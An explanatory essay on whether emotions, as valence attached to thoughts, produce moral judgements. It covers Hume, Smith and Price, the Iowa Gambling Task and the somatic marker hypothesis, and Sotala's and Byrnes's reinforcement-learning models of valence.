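# Emotion as the valence attached to thoughts, and its role in human moral judgement

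## What it means to say that emotions tag thoughts and shape moral judgement

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what emotion contributes to moral judgement. On one view, emotions are mental mechanisms common to all humans that mark particular thoughts as good or bad, and moral judgements come at least partly from those marks. On the opposing view, people first see or work out that an act is wrong, and the emotion follows. Philosophers were already debating this in the eighteenth century, before anyone had studied it experimentally.

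Suppose a woman remembers that her brother promised to drive their mother to hospital and never turned up. The thought that he broke his promise has a bad valence. She also feels anger, which quickens her pulse and brings back other occasions when he let people down, and she judges that he did wrong. In ordinary life the thought, valence, emotion and moral verdict come so close together that she would hardly separate them, but they don't always occur together. A cancelled train might strike her as just as bad, but there would be nobody to condemn. She can read about a stranger's broken promise and think it wrong while feeling next to nothing. If she learns that a lorry hit her brother's car on the way, she will withdraw the verdict at once, though the anger may take another hour to fade.

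### Valence, affect, appraisal and emotion

Valence is the positive or negative evaluation attached to a thought, an object or an option. Some writers use the word for a feeling of pleasantness or unpleasantness. Others use it for a signal that steers choice towards some options and away from others, whether or not anyone feels it. Affect is the broader term for any state that has valence, from rage and grief to moods and faint likes and dislikes.

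An emotion involves more than its valence. Anger, disgust and contempt are all unpleasant, yet they lead people to do different things. Psychologists usually explain the difference by appraisal, the evaluation of an event that sets off the emotion. Sadness, for example, comes from the appraisal that something valued is lost. *Emotion and moral judgment* (Avramova and Inbar, 2013), a review of the field, describes studies in which a threat to oneself set off anger and an urge to approach the offender. Another person's impurity set off disgust, and another's incompetence set off contempt, and both emotions made people want to keep away.

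The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby argue in *Emotions* that it is a mistake to contrast emotion with thinking. They picture the mind as a large collection of specialised programs for tasks such as recognising faces, finding food and managing sleep. These programs would interfere with each other if they all ran at once, since nobody can sleep while running from a lion. They propose that emotions coordinate the programs by switching some on, switching others off and adjusting the rest. On their account, each emotion detects the cues of a situation that our ancestors met repeatedly and in which mistakes were harmful. Once triggered, it resets attention, memory, inference, goals and heart rate together, along with what they call the "affective coloration of events and stimuli".

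That last item is the tagging of thoughts. On this account, the woman's anger is a cognitive process because it takes in the information that an agreement was broken at a cost to her family, and changes how her mind handles related information: which memories come up, what she infers about her brother's motives, and how bad each new detail seems. The feeling is one part of that process. Cosmides and Tooby offer a framework more than a finding, and it treats valence as only one of an emotion's many outputs, so someone could accept it and still doubt that valence is what shapes moral judgement. The framework also implies that an emotion can be triggered when it should not be, because it responds to ancestral cues that may mean something else today.

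In the study of learning, a reward is the immediate signal that something is good or bad, and it can be negative, as pain is. A value function is a learned estimate of future reward. The woman's dismay in the hospital car park is a negative reward. Her reluctance, a year later, to ask her brother for a lift comes from a value function. Nothing bad has happened yet, but the thought of relying on him already seems worse than the thought of taking a taxi. One proposal is that the body carries such estimates through somatic markers, learned bodily signals that the neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks mark options as good or bad before anyone reasons about them.

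### Why the machinery might be panhuman

An emotion is panhuman if it has the same basic design in all normally developing humans. The main argument for expecting emotions to be panhuman comes from genetics and does not depend on data about emotions. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) ask why we should suppose that there is one human nature when every person is genetically unique. Their answer depends on sexual reproduction. A complex adaptation, whether an organ or a mental mechanism, has many parts that work only in combination, and building it takes hundreds or thousands of genes acting together. Sexual reproduction breaks up such sets of genes because each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes. If only some people carried the genes for a complex mechanism, hardly any child would inherit the full set.

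If a mechanism needs 100 genes, and 90% of people carry each one independently of the others, the chance that one person has all of them is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. Selection cannot maintain a mechanism that almost nobody has, so practically everyone must have the genes.

A mechanism can have the same design in everyone and still vary in strength. Stomachs, for example, differ in size and shape but all have the same layout. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a mechanism for aggression that everybody has, with an inherited difference in how easily it goes off, so that some people have a "shorter fuse" than others. A study showing that hot temper runs in families is therefore no evidence against a common design. Heritability measures how much of the *difference* between people comes from genetic differences, so having two legs has a heritability of zero, even though genes specify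 it.

The argument allows some exceptions. One gene can switch between two designs when everybody carries the instructions for both. The sexes arise this way, and Tooby and Cosmides expect sexual jealousy to differ somewhat in kind between men and women. A mechanism can also go unused, so a person who never had cause for jealousy may never have felt it. And the same mechanism will produce different behaviour in people with different upbringings and customs.

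A bigger limitation is that the argument shows only that if an emotion is a complex adaptation, everyone has it. We cannot learn from population genetics whether shame, for example, is such an adaptation or something people in certain cultures learn to assemble from simpler reactions. Answering that requires evidence from many societies. The idea of shared evolved machinery also appeared early in writing on artificial intelligence. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) traced the stories humans tell about AIs to human social instincts and their evolution.

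### Hume, Smith and the rationalist reply

Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgements are based on emotions or made of them. Its classic statement is by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, and in the section that follows it. Hume argues that moral distinctions cannot come from reason alone, because moral opinions move people to act, while reason only discovers what is true or false and by itself moves nobody. He also asks the reader to examine a wilful murder. You will find passions, motives, intentions and thoughts in it, he writes, but you will not find the vice until you look into yourself and find "a sentiment of disapprobation". He adds that an oak sapling that overtops and kills its parent tree stands in the same relation to it as a murderous child to a father, yet nobody blames the sapling.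 He concludes that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". The valence he means is a feeling, but displeasure counts as moral only when it comes from considering a character in general, apart from one's own interests. He says this feeling is often so gentle that people mistake it for an idea. This may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a person who reports no emotion might still have had a faint one.

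In *Of Those Systems Which Make Reason the Principle of Approbation*, a chapter of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith grants that people settle most moral questions by general rules, which reason forms by induction from many cases. He thinks this is fortunate, because feelings shift with health and mood. But he says that the first perceptions of right and wrong, on which the rules are based, come from "immediate sense and feeling". In his view, reason can show that one thing is a means to another, but it cannot make anything agreeable for its own sake. So an adult might condemn a broken promise by rule and feel nothing, although the rule exists only because such conduct once displeased people. If Smith is right, dulling someone's emotions for an afternoon should leave most of their moral judgements unchanged, and lacking emotion from early childhood should impair moral judgement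 far more than losing it in middle age.

Rationalism is the view that reason can produce moral judgements without emotion. The Welsh minister Richard Price defended it in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758), where he argues that the understanding perceives that an act is wrong much as it perceives that two lines are equal. Pleasure or disgust generally accompanies the perception, but Price calls such feelings "merely their effects and concomitants", as distinct from the perception as the pleasure of discovering a truth is from the truth itself. If wrongness were a sensation, he says, nobody could ever be mistaken about it, and an act would become more or less right as our feelings grew stronger or weaker. Price thinks the understanding grasps basic moral truths immediately, without long chains of argument, so the speed of a moral judgement is not in itself evidence that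 emotion produced it.

Both sides ask readers to examine their own minds. Price is sure that an honest observer will find a perception of truth there, but Hume had already warned that people mistake calm feelings for such perceptions, so introspection can't settle the dispute.

### Three claims about emotion, and what would support them

Modern psychologists are divided along similar lines. Avramova and Inbar place Jonathan Haidt at one extreme, with his view that a flash of negative affect lies behind nearly every judgement of immorality. They place Huebner and colleagues at the other, with the view that the evidence is insufficient to show that emotion produces moral intuitions at all. Avramova and Inbar define moral judgement as an evaluation of other people's actions and character, which is separate from how the person judging behaves. Their rule of thumb for distinguishing it from taste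 is that a moral judgement nearly always includes a belief that someone deserves reward or punishment, even if only praise or gossip. They separate three claims of increasing strength.

The weakest claim is that emotions follow from moral judgements. Price could have accepted it, and today's sceptics do. To support it, researchers show people wrongdoing and measure their feelings or facial movements. In one experiment that the review describes, violations of purity and fairness activated facial muscles associated with disgust, while harm activated those associated with anger, and this activity predicted how severely people then judged the wrongdoing. Results like these establish that emotion and judgement go together, but strictly the claim also needs evidence that the judgement comes first. The order remains unclear because people may judge silently before their faces react and give their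 rating only afterwards.

A stronger claim is that emotions amplify moral judgements, so that wrong acts seem more wrong. To test this, an experimenter has to change the emotion rather than just measure it, while keeping the act the same, and see whether people judge the act more harshly. The emotion may be integral, meaning the act itself causes it, or incidental, meaning it comes from an unrelated source such as a bad smell in the room. Incidental emotion gives a cleaner test because its source carries no information about the act. The effect should also be confined to acts that break a moral rule. For example, anger should make people judge tax evasion and mugging more harshly, but not bad dancing. If it lowers all ratings equally, it is making people more negative in general rather than specifically amplifying their moral judgements.

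The strongest of the three claims is that emotions moralize, meaning they can make a neutral act seem wrong. To support it, a study would have to start with an act that participants consider innocent, such as a student representative choosing topics for a discussion, and show that an added emotion makes them judge it wrong. A shift in ratings from "perfectly fine" to "slightly less fine" would not be enough. Neutral acts are also hard to find. Royzman and colleagues re-examined breaches of table manners that earlier researchers had treated as harmless, and found that ordinary people thought the breaches did affect others badly, by disgusting them or making them uncomfortable. Participants who condemn such acts may be responding to a harm that the experimenter overlooked.

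In 2013 Avramova and Inbar judged the support ample for the first claim, substantial for amplification and very limited for moralizing. Their judgement on amplification relied a good deal on disgust experiments, which other laboratories have since repeated.

Even a clear demonstration that emotion can make people judge a neutral act wrong would not prove that moral judgement *requires* emotion. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that it does. In his view, to judge an act wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it, so emotion is both necessary and sufficient for the judgement. Raising people's emotions in a laboratory cannot test whether emotion is necessary. Researchers need to study people whose emotions are weak or missing, through brain damage or as part of their personality, and check whether their verdicts differ too. Royzman and colleagues point to an everyday difficulty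 for Prinz: people condemn tax evasion without feeling much about it. Smith would answer that they are applying a rule. On that account, emotion has a role in the history of the judgement but need not be present each time.

This leaves four questions, which call for different kinds of evidence. The first is whether thoughts and options carry marks of good and bad that guide choice. Evidence on this comes from choices in a card game and from computational models of the mind. The second is whether all humans have the same machinery for making the marks, which researchers have studied by comparing facial expressions, emotion words and shame across cultures. The third is whether the machinery produces moral judgements or only accompanies them. Here the evidence comes from patients with brain damage, disgust experiments and psychopathic offenders. The fourth is whether anyone can model such a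 mechanism well enough to build it into a machine, or find something like it in a machine that already exists.

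## The Iowa card game: bodily signals that mark options as good or bad

Damasio developed the idea of somatic markers while studying patients who had kept their intelligence but made ruinous decisions. One patient, known as EVR or Elliot, had a brain tumour that led to the loss of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, on both sides. Afterwards he could not plan ahead, and he tended to choose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities. Yet he scored normally or better on tests of reasoning, according to *The somatic marker hypothesis* (2006), a critical review of the evidence by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence.

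Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes the same pattern in other patients with vmPFC damage. Their IQ, memory, language and attention are normal, and they can still use their social knowledge in the laboratory. But outside it, they make choices they would not have made before the damage, and lose money, friends and standing as a result.

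These patients also showed little emotion in situations that make other people emotional. Damasio's team measured their skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so roughly indicates bodily arousal. A sudden loud noise raised it as usual, but pictures of mutilated bodies or social disasters did not. The pictures did raise it in healthy people and in patients with damage outside the frontal lobes. Damasio inferred that the patients had lost the bodily reactions that depend on past experience with a kind of situation, and that this loss helped explain their bad decisions.

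### How a somatic marker is supposed to work

Suppose a man lends money to a charming acquaintance who never repays him. When he realises he won't get the money back, his stomach tightens and his heart speeds up. According to the somatic marker hypothesis, his vmPFC then records a link between that kind of situation and that kind of bodily state. It stores only the link, while other parts of the brain store the facts.

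A year later another charming acquaintance proposes a deal. The man recalls the relevant facts and imagines how things might turn out. At almost the same moment, his vmPFC acts on the amygdala and other structures that control the body, and they bring back something like the earlier state. This can happen in two ways. In the "body loop", his stomach tightens and his brain registers the change. In the "as if" loop, the brain regions that represent the body take on the pattern they would have if his stomach had tightened, but his body does not change. Damasio suspects the second route may be more common.

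Either way, the bodily pattern occurs together with the imagined outcome and marks it as bad. The man may notice it as a gut feeling that serves as an alarm, but it can bias him against the deal even if he doesn't. So for Damasio, valence is a signal that steers choice, whether or not it is felt. It rules out some options early, leaving few enough for the man to reason through. Without markers, all the options look much alike, and he has to work through them by logic, slowly and with many mistakes.

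Damasio's patients do well on tests of logic but have difficulty choosing what to do when the outcome is uncertain. *Spock's Dirty Little Secret*, a 2009 post by the blogger pjeby, calls somatic markers the "tiny XML tags of the mind" and goes further than the evidence in concluding that people could not reason at all without emotion. One of pjeby's readers objected that people with damaged emotional centres can still tell truth from falsehood.

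### The rules, and how people played

No standard test detected this difficulty, so Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa devised a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task, and published it in 1994. The player receives $2,000 in play money and takes one card at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the player how the penalties are arranged, or that the game will stop after 100 cards.

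| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

*Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists deck A's penalties as $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350. Ten cards from that deck therefore bring in 10 × $100 = $1,000 and cost $1,250, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from deck C bring in 10 × $50 = $500 and cost 5 × $50 = $250, a net gain of $250.

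The 1994 study compared 44 healthy people with six vmPFC patients. The healthy players tried every deck, began to favour C and D, and had settled on them by about halfway. The patients kept choosing mostly from A and B until they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. Elliot played several times and never improved. The Iowa team also tried a version in which the good decks had large penalties up front and even larger rewards later. The patients played that version badly too, so neither a weakness for big wins nor indifference to losses could be the whole explanation.

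Next the team recorded skin conductance during play. In healthy players, it rose in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and this anticipatory response grew as the game went on. The patients showed no anticipatory response, though they reacted normally when they lost money. This suggests that they registered the punishment but formed no signal to warn them next time.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) stopped ten healthy players and six patients after 20 cards, and again after every ten, to ask what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around card 50 and could say clearly which were bad by around card 80, though about 30% never could. But the healthy players had begun to show anticipatory responses and to prefer the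 good decks before they reported even a hunch. Half of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. The team concluded that unconscious biases guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without such biases may not be enough for people to choose well.

### What players know, and when they know it

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa team had asked the wrong questions, because someone invited to "tell me all you know" may leave out anything that still seems tentative. They gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. The students rated each deck, estimated its usual win, average penalty and number of penalties in ten cards, and named the deck they would choose if they could keep only one. Maia and McClelland used these estimates to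 calculate what each student should expect from each deck. A student who thinks that deck B pays $100 a card, with one penalty of $1,250 in every ten, should expect to lose $25 a card on average ($100 − 1/10 × $1,250 = −$25). Another 20 students answered the original questions, as a check.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of playing well. They counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average results for that player up to that point. They did this because the $100 decks have better results early in the game, so a player who prefers them then is making sensible use of the results so far.

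As early as the first questions, after 20 cards, most of the students could identify one of their two best decks. Almost everyone who was choosing well could do so, and the students' answers were generally better than their choices. Maia and McClelland add that the 1997 evidence that people chose well before having any hunch was not statistically significant. They don't claim to have ruled out unconscious biases, since people may know something without using it when they choose, but the game no longer gives a reason to believe in such biases.

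In their reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) say that this criticism doesn't address their main claim, which is that an emotional signal assists the decision whether or not the player also has conscious knowledge. They return to the patients who knew which decks were bad, chose from them anyway and had no anticipatory skin response, and ask why these patients lacked the response if knowledge produces it.

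This is a good question, though Dunn and colleagues fairly describe the reply as a retreat from the team's earlier emphasis on unconscious signals. Maia and McClelland had already suggested an answer. In a healthy brain, conscious knowledge might drive both the choice and the sweating, and vmPFC damage might disconnect that knowledge from both. The patients do show that someone can know an option is bad and still take it, but not that this happens because a signal about the body is missing.

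### Patients who cannot change course

The order of the cards offers a different explanation of the patients' play. Deck B pays $100 repeatedly before its first penalty, so players learn to like it and then have to unlearn that, which psychologists call reversal learning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that vmPFC patients could learn which of two options paid off but had trouble when the payoffs were swapped. Fellows and Farah then changed only the order of the Iowa cards, so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and the patients played as well as healthy people.

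Maia and McClelland think this explains the deficit better than the Iowa team's idea that patients are insensitive to future consequences. In this game a penalty comes with the card that causes it, so even a player who thought only about the next card could learn to avoid the bad decks.

Bechara and colleagues answer that some vmPFC patients do very well on simpler tests that require them to reverse what they have learned. In the card game, patients leave a bad deck after a penalty, as healthy players do, but they go back to it sooner and more often. Bechara and colleagues also argue that reversal needs a "stop" signal, which is a somatic marker. That may be so, but if every failure to reverse counts as a missing marker, results from the reshuffled decks can no longer be used to decide between the two explanations. Dunn and colleagues point out that reversal learning does not require an intact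 amygdala, which is central to Damasio's account.

On valence, though, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Some patients in reversal experiments could report that the payoffs had changed but kept responding in the old way. On either account, what these patients could say about an option no longer matched whatever was guiding their choices.

Healthy players are also less far-sighted than the original results suggested. Chiu and colleagues counted the choices from each deck in Maia and McClelland's data. The students who answered the original questions took an average of 27 cards from deck B and 14.4 from deck A, though the two decks lose the same amount on average. They took about as many from B as from either of the good decks. Losses in deck B are large but rare, while deck A produces a loss half the time. If players carry a learned mark for each deck, it seems to depend more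 on how often they have lost money from the deck than on how much they have lost.

### Whether the signal comes from the body

Skin conductance is an awkward measure of valence because it rises with excitement as well as dread. In the original game, the bad decks also have the biggest swings between winning and losing. Tomb and colleagues built a version in which the good decks had the biggest swings, and the anticipatory responses were larger before good choices. Damasio's team replied that these responses could be positive markers. If so, the player needs some other bodily signal to distinguish positive markers from negative ones, and in 2004 Maia and McClelland noted that the team had not yet found one.

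The effects have turned out to be small as well. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, pooled the studies of healthy players. Across 15 studies, people with stronger anticipatory responses played somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.22, or about 5% of the variation in performance. The difference that matters most to the hypothesis, between responses to bad decks and to good ones, was only 0.10 across eight studies. Even that may be too high, because the two studies with large differences had 12 participants each, and the pattern of results suggested that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished.

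Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, used a simpler game. In the first of two studies, each with 36 people, players chose between two machines and won or lost ten points each time. They won half the time on one machine throughout, and on the other they won 70% of the time for the first 40 rounds and 30% after that. The second study was longer and changed the odds twice. Players found the better machine and partly adjusted when the odds changed, but their anticipatory skin conductance did not reliably predict good choices in either study. The samples were small, and Wright and Rakow call for much larger ones.

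A more direct test is to study people whose brains receive less information from their bodies. Dunn and colleagues describe six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that produce responses such as sweating. These patients played better than healthy people, and patients with spinal cord injuries at the neck played normally. Defenders of the hypothesis can say that bodily signals still reached the brain by other routes, or that the "as if" loop replaced them. Dunn and colleagues object that no experiment could block every route at once, so the theory is very hard to refute. In *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, the philosopher Colombetti (2008) thinks part of the problem is that Damasio never formulated his idea clearly and that it contains at least two hypotheses with different predictions.

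Researchers still disagree about how people learn the game. The 2025 review *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* describes a cognitive account and an emotional account, in which emotion comes before explicit knowledge and contributes to it.

The card game gives good support to the claim that people learn from wins and losses to treat some options as better than others, and that this learned valence is partly separate from what they can say about the options. This claim is more modest than Damasio's, because the valence could be a value function with no bodily signal in it. Learned valence also does not always help. Dunn and colleagues cite an investment game in which vmPFC patients earned more than healthy players because earlier losses did not put them off.

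A bad deck, however, is bad only for the person who draws from it. Players don't think the deck deserves to be punished, and by Avramova and Inbar's rule of thumb, nearly every moral judgement includes the belief that someone deserves punishment. A person could also be very bad at looking after their own interests and still have ordinary views about lying or cruelty. To find out whether vmPFC damage alters those views, researchers had to ask the patients about right and wrong.

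## Two computational models: Sotala's concepts with affect and Byrnes's valence of thoughts

Card players learn which decks reduce their winnings. Most people also think slavery is bad, though they have never lost anything by it. Kaj Sotala and Steve Byrnes have each proposed that the same kind of learning explains both. Sotala published his version in 2016, when he was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, published his in 2023.

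Both models draw on reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn what to do from rewards and punishments. Sotala and Byrnes built them from other people's findings and ran no experiments themselves. Neither model needs the bodily signals that Damasio calls somatic markers.

### Values as concepts that carry a feeling

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, wanted to specify exactly what a machine must learn to acquire human values. Economists define preferences by what people choose, and he thinks this leaves out too much. For example, in one psychological test, children get the treats from the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and end up with two, although they understand the rule. Their choices alone would suggest that they prefer fewer treats.

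His own definition starts from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave many surviving descendants. An animal cannot observe how its actions affect that number, but it can learn from pain, hunger and sweetness. Sotala therefore expects evolution to have selected a reward function, an inborn rule for what counts as rewarding or punishing, that led our ancestors to do things that helped them reproduce. He cites simulations by Singh and colleagues in which agents could do nothing useful for the first half of their lives. The best reward function for these agents rewarded practising simple skills that they would need later, which may be why children enjoy play for its own sake.

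During its lifetime, the brain learns a value function to predict these rewards. Since no situation recurs exactly, the brain also has to work out which situations to treat as alike, and Sotala thinks it uses concepts to do this. He points to a DeepMind program from 2015 that learned to play Atari games. Researchers found that it represented Space Invaders screens with similar expected rewards close together even if they looked different, and placed screens that looked alike further apart if their expected rewards differed.

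Sotala defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which we have previously received rewards, so that we come to value the concepts and the situations for their own sake. A girl whose friends have often stood up for her might form a concept of loyalty this way, and keep valuing loyalty even when it brings her no reward. Sotala suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function as a "context-sensitive affective gloss" on such concepts. By affect he means a feeling, so in his model valence is felt pleasantness or unpleasantness.

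The gloss changes with circumstances, as a value function should. Rats usually dislike intensely salty tastes, but rats that are short of salt want and like them. A street that seems pleasant by day can seem threatening to someone walking home alone at night. Affect also spreads from a bad event to whatever might lead to it. Someone who is afraid of snakes may at first turn down a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious about any occasion when somebody might suggest one. Reinforcement learners update their value estimates in much the same way. These parallels make the idea plausible, but they do not show that the feeling itself stores the value, because a signal that nobody feels could change and spread in the same way.

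Sotala also gives emotions a role that comes from appraisal. The psychologists Roseman and Smith point out that the death of a parent and the birth of a child, which have nothing physical in common, can both make someone sad if the person appraises each as the loss of something valued. A man could even be sad about losing a chance that no human has ever had, such as the chance to clone himself. Sotala infers that appraisals give the brain information about which situations are alike in ways that mattered in evolution, so that it can learn about them together. For example, a person can appraise both an unpaid loan and a missed lift to hospital as betrayals, and what she learns from one will affect how she reacts to the other.

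Appraisals can speed up learning too, at least in a very simple simulation. Marinier and Laird built an agent that evaluated its own progress and treated the resulting emotions as rewards. It learned faster than an agent that received a reward only when it reached the goal.

Sotala raises a doubt about his own account, based on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that "wanting" something and "liking" it depend on different brain processes, and that some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. If an animal can be driven to pursue what it doesn't enjoy, affect cannot contain the whole value function. Sotala concentrates on liking anyway, because he feels that the values people care about involve it, while wanting without liking is closer to an unwelcome compulsion. This conjecture, which he calls preliminary, is reasonable as a view about which values a machine should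 respect, but it isn't evidence about how the brain stores them.

Sotala applies the model to morality using a story from Haidt. An adult brother and sister have sex once, using two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people immediately say this was wrong, then give reasons that the story has ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects. Sotala suggests that people may have an evolved aversion to sex with their own siblings. The concept of incest would then carry strong negative affect, and people would condemn it immediately. This explains why the reaction is fast and hard to justify. It explains less well why people who are revolted at the thought of doing something themselves judge that others were wrong to do it. Many people, for example, are revolted by the thought of eating snails but have no moral objection to others eating them.

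### A number that keeps or discards a thought

Byrnes instead attaches valence to whole thoughts and distinguishes it from pleasure. He introduces this account in *Valence series 1. Introduction*, the first of five blog posts from December 2023. Suppose it occurs to you that you could open the window. You may open it, or the idea may go away. Byrnes proposes that one part of the brain produces the thought and another part assigns it a single number, its valence. If the number is positive, the thought stays and grows stronger, and if it includes a plan to move right now, you will probably move. If the number is negative, the brain drops the thought and finds another, partly at random.

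He compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming in the same direction while the signal is good and otherwise turns in a random direction. He guesses that the human signal descends from a similar mechanism in a worm-like ancestor that lived 600 million years ago.

For Byrnes, valence is a signal that steers what people think and do. Someone solving an equation may consider subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help and try something else. The thought of subtracting 3 has negative valence, but it is hardly unpleasant. A cold person may climb the stairs to fetch a sweater without enjoying the climb. The thought of getting the sweater has positive valence because it includes the expected warmth.

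In *Valence series 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes proposes that a thought's valence is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, with weights that depend on what the person is paying attention to. His example of mixed feelings is going to the gym. A woman might think of it as keeping her New Year's resolution, or as an hour in a loud, cold, smelly building. The numbers below are invented to show how the weighting would work.

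| Part of the thought | Valence of the part | Weight when she thinks about her resolution | Weight when she thinks about the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the gym | −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Keeping her resolution | +5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Noise, cold and smell | −4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Valence of the whole thought** | | **+2.3** | **−2.2** |

In the first case the total is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.6 × 5 + 0.1 × (−4) = +2.3, so the thought stays and she may pick up her bag. In the second it is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × (−4) = −2.2, and she starts thinking about something else. The trip is the same in both cases, so Byrnes concludes that only particular thoughts about the trip have valence, not the trip itself.

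Simple addition does not easily explain thoughts about enemies. Someone who hates a political movement will enjoy the thought of its defeat, although the movement is part of that thought and has negative valence. Byrnes rewrote his answer in June 2026, and he now distinguishes the brain's learned guess about a thought's valence from the valence the thought actually receives. Only the guess is roughly additive, and inborn circuits can override it, as he thinks they do when people enjoy an enemy's defeat. He explains other cases differently. For example, a driver who is pleased at the idea of avoiding traffic may be picturing clear roads, which have positive valence themselves. He says he is unsure of the details.

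This matters for moral thoughts because their meaning depends so much on how their parts are combined. "He betrayed her" and "she betrayed him" have the same parts but different meanings. Byrnes can reply that a combination, such as an enemy as the target of one's anger, may count as a part with its own valence. But if any combination can count as a part, additivity rules out very little.

### Where the valence comes from

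Byrnes traces all valence back to innate drives, which are circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that produce reward or punishment signals in certain situations. Pain sets off one circuit, and eating when hungry sets off another. He thinks there are probably hundreds, including social ones related to compassion, revenge, guilt and being liked. These drives differ from goals such as getting out of debt, which a person can't have before learning what debt is.

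Most thoughts do not trigger a drive strongly, and for these the brain relies on its learned guess. The standard method by which a reinforcement learner improves its guesses is temporal-difference learning, which uses this update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of a situation s, s′ is the next situation, and r is the reward received on the way. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves at each step. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when worse.

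Byrnes claims only that the brain's method has "some relation" to this one, which he explains in *Valence series Appendix A*. When no drive intervenes, his model reduces to the standard update with r = 0 and γ = 1, and s and s′ can be two successive thoughts. Suppose the woman thinks about her resolution (+2.3) and this reminds her of the cold building (−2.2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the valence of the first thought falls to 2.3 + 0.1 × (−2.2 − 2.3) = 1.85. If her mind keeps going back and forth while she stays on the sofa, the two valences move toward each other, so the resolution becomes less motivating and the building less off-putting.

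When a drive takes over completely, the guess moves towards the drive's signal instead. If a massage produces a signal of +6, the valence of thinking about massages climbs towards +6. Byrnes identifies this signal with pleasure and displeasure. Between the two extremes, the actual valence is a weighted average of the guess and the pleasure signal. For the person on the stairs, the guess might be +3 and the pleasure −1. If the guess has a weight of 0.7, the valence is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−1) = +1.8, so he keeps climbing even though he dislikes it. This is how Byrnes explains wanting without liking, which Sotala had to leave aside.

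A reader objected that an inborn circuit could hardly recognise an email from a close friend or the successful end of a research project, yet both give pleasure. Byrnes answered that the circuit receives input from dozens or hundreds of learned predictors of things like disgust and bodily arousal, and he added a note in April 2026 to make this clearer. The genes would then not need to specify what a friend or an email is. This answer is possible, but Byrnes does not yet know how most of these social circuits work. He also warned that he had thought less about the appendix than about the rest of the series, and that there was perhaps a 30% chance he would later think the appendix was wrong in an important way.

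### Moral reasoning as a train of thoughts with valence

Suppose a woman who wants to do the right thing is deciding whether to report a colleague for padding his expenses. On Byrnes's account, she has a series of thoughts, each with a valence. Reasoning plays a real part in this process, but valence drives every step. She pictures the colleague's children if he loses his job, tells herself not to rush, and wonders what her friends would think if they could read her mind. Some of these thoughts conflict, so she has further thoughts about them, while her brain keeps revising both her beliefs and her desires.

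Byrnes argues that valence is necessary by imagining someone who insists that trousers must have an even number of belt loops, because otherwise they would have an odd number. Nobody would care, but people do care when told that a principle will bring justice to the oppressed, because that idea already has positive valence for them. The argument is close to Hume's claim that reason alone moves nobody, and Price's answer to Hume can be made here too. Someone to whom a child's suffering meant nothing would not be moved to help, but she might still understand that letting the child suffer was wrong. Byrnes explains well why people act on moral judgements, but he says less about whether someone could make the judgement without having the motive.

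He is also less concerned than Avramova and Inbar with what makes a judgement moral. He thinks the difference between "this is the right thing to do" and "I want to do this" is fuzzy and learned. People tend to use moral words for desires that they are glad to have and that others approve of. A smoker who is trying to quit can want a cigarette and dislike wanting it, so smoking would not be one of his values. This account works better for decisions about one's own conduct than for blame, which involves a belief about what somebody else deserves.

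The valence a person attaches to a concept can also differ from their judgement of particular cases. Byrnes and a friend tend to agree on specific questions of economic policy, yet the word "capitalism" has positive valence for Byrnes and negative valence for the friend. He treats the valence of a broad concept as a learned rule of thumb for judging plans that involve it, and such a rule will often be wrong about particular plans. Speaking is itself an act with its own valence. When a man says that he cares about his family, the valence of saying so depends heavily on how the words will sound. If Byrnes is right, people who tell an experimenter that an act is wrong may partly be reporting how it would feel to give a different answer.

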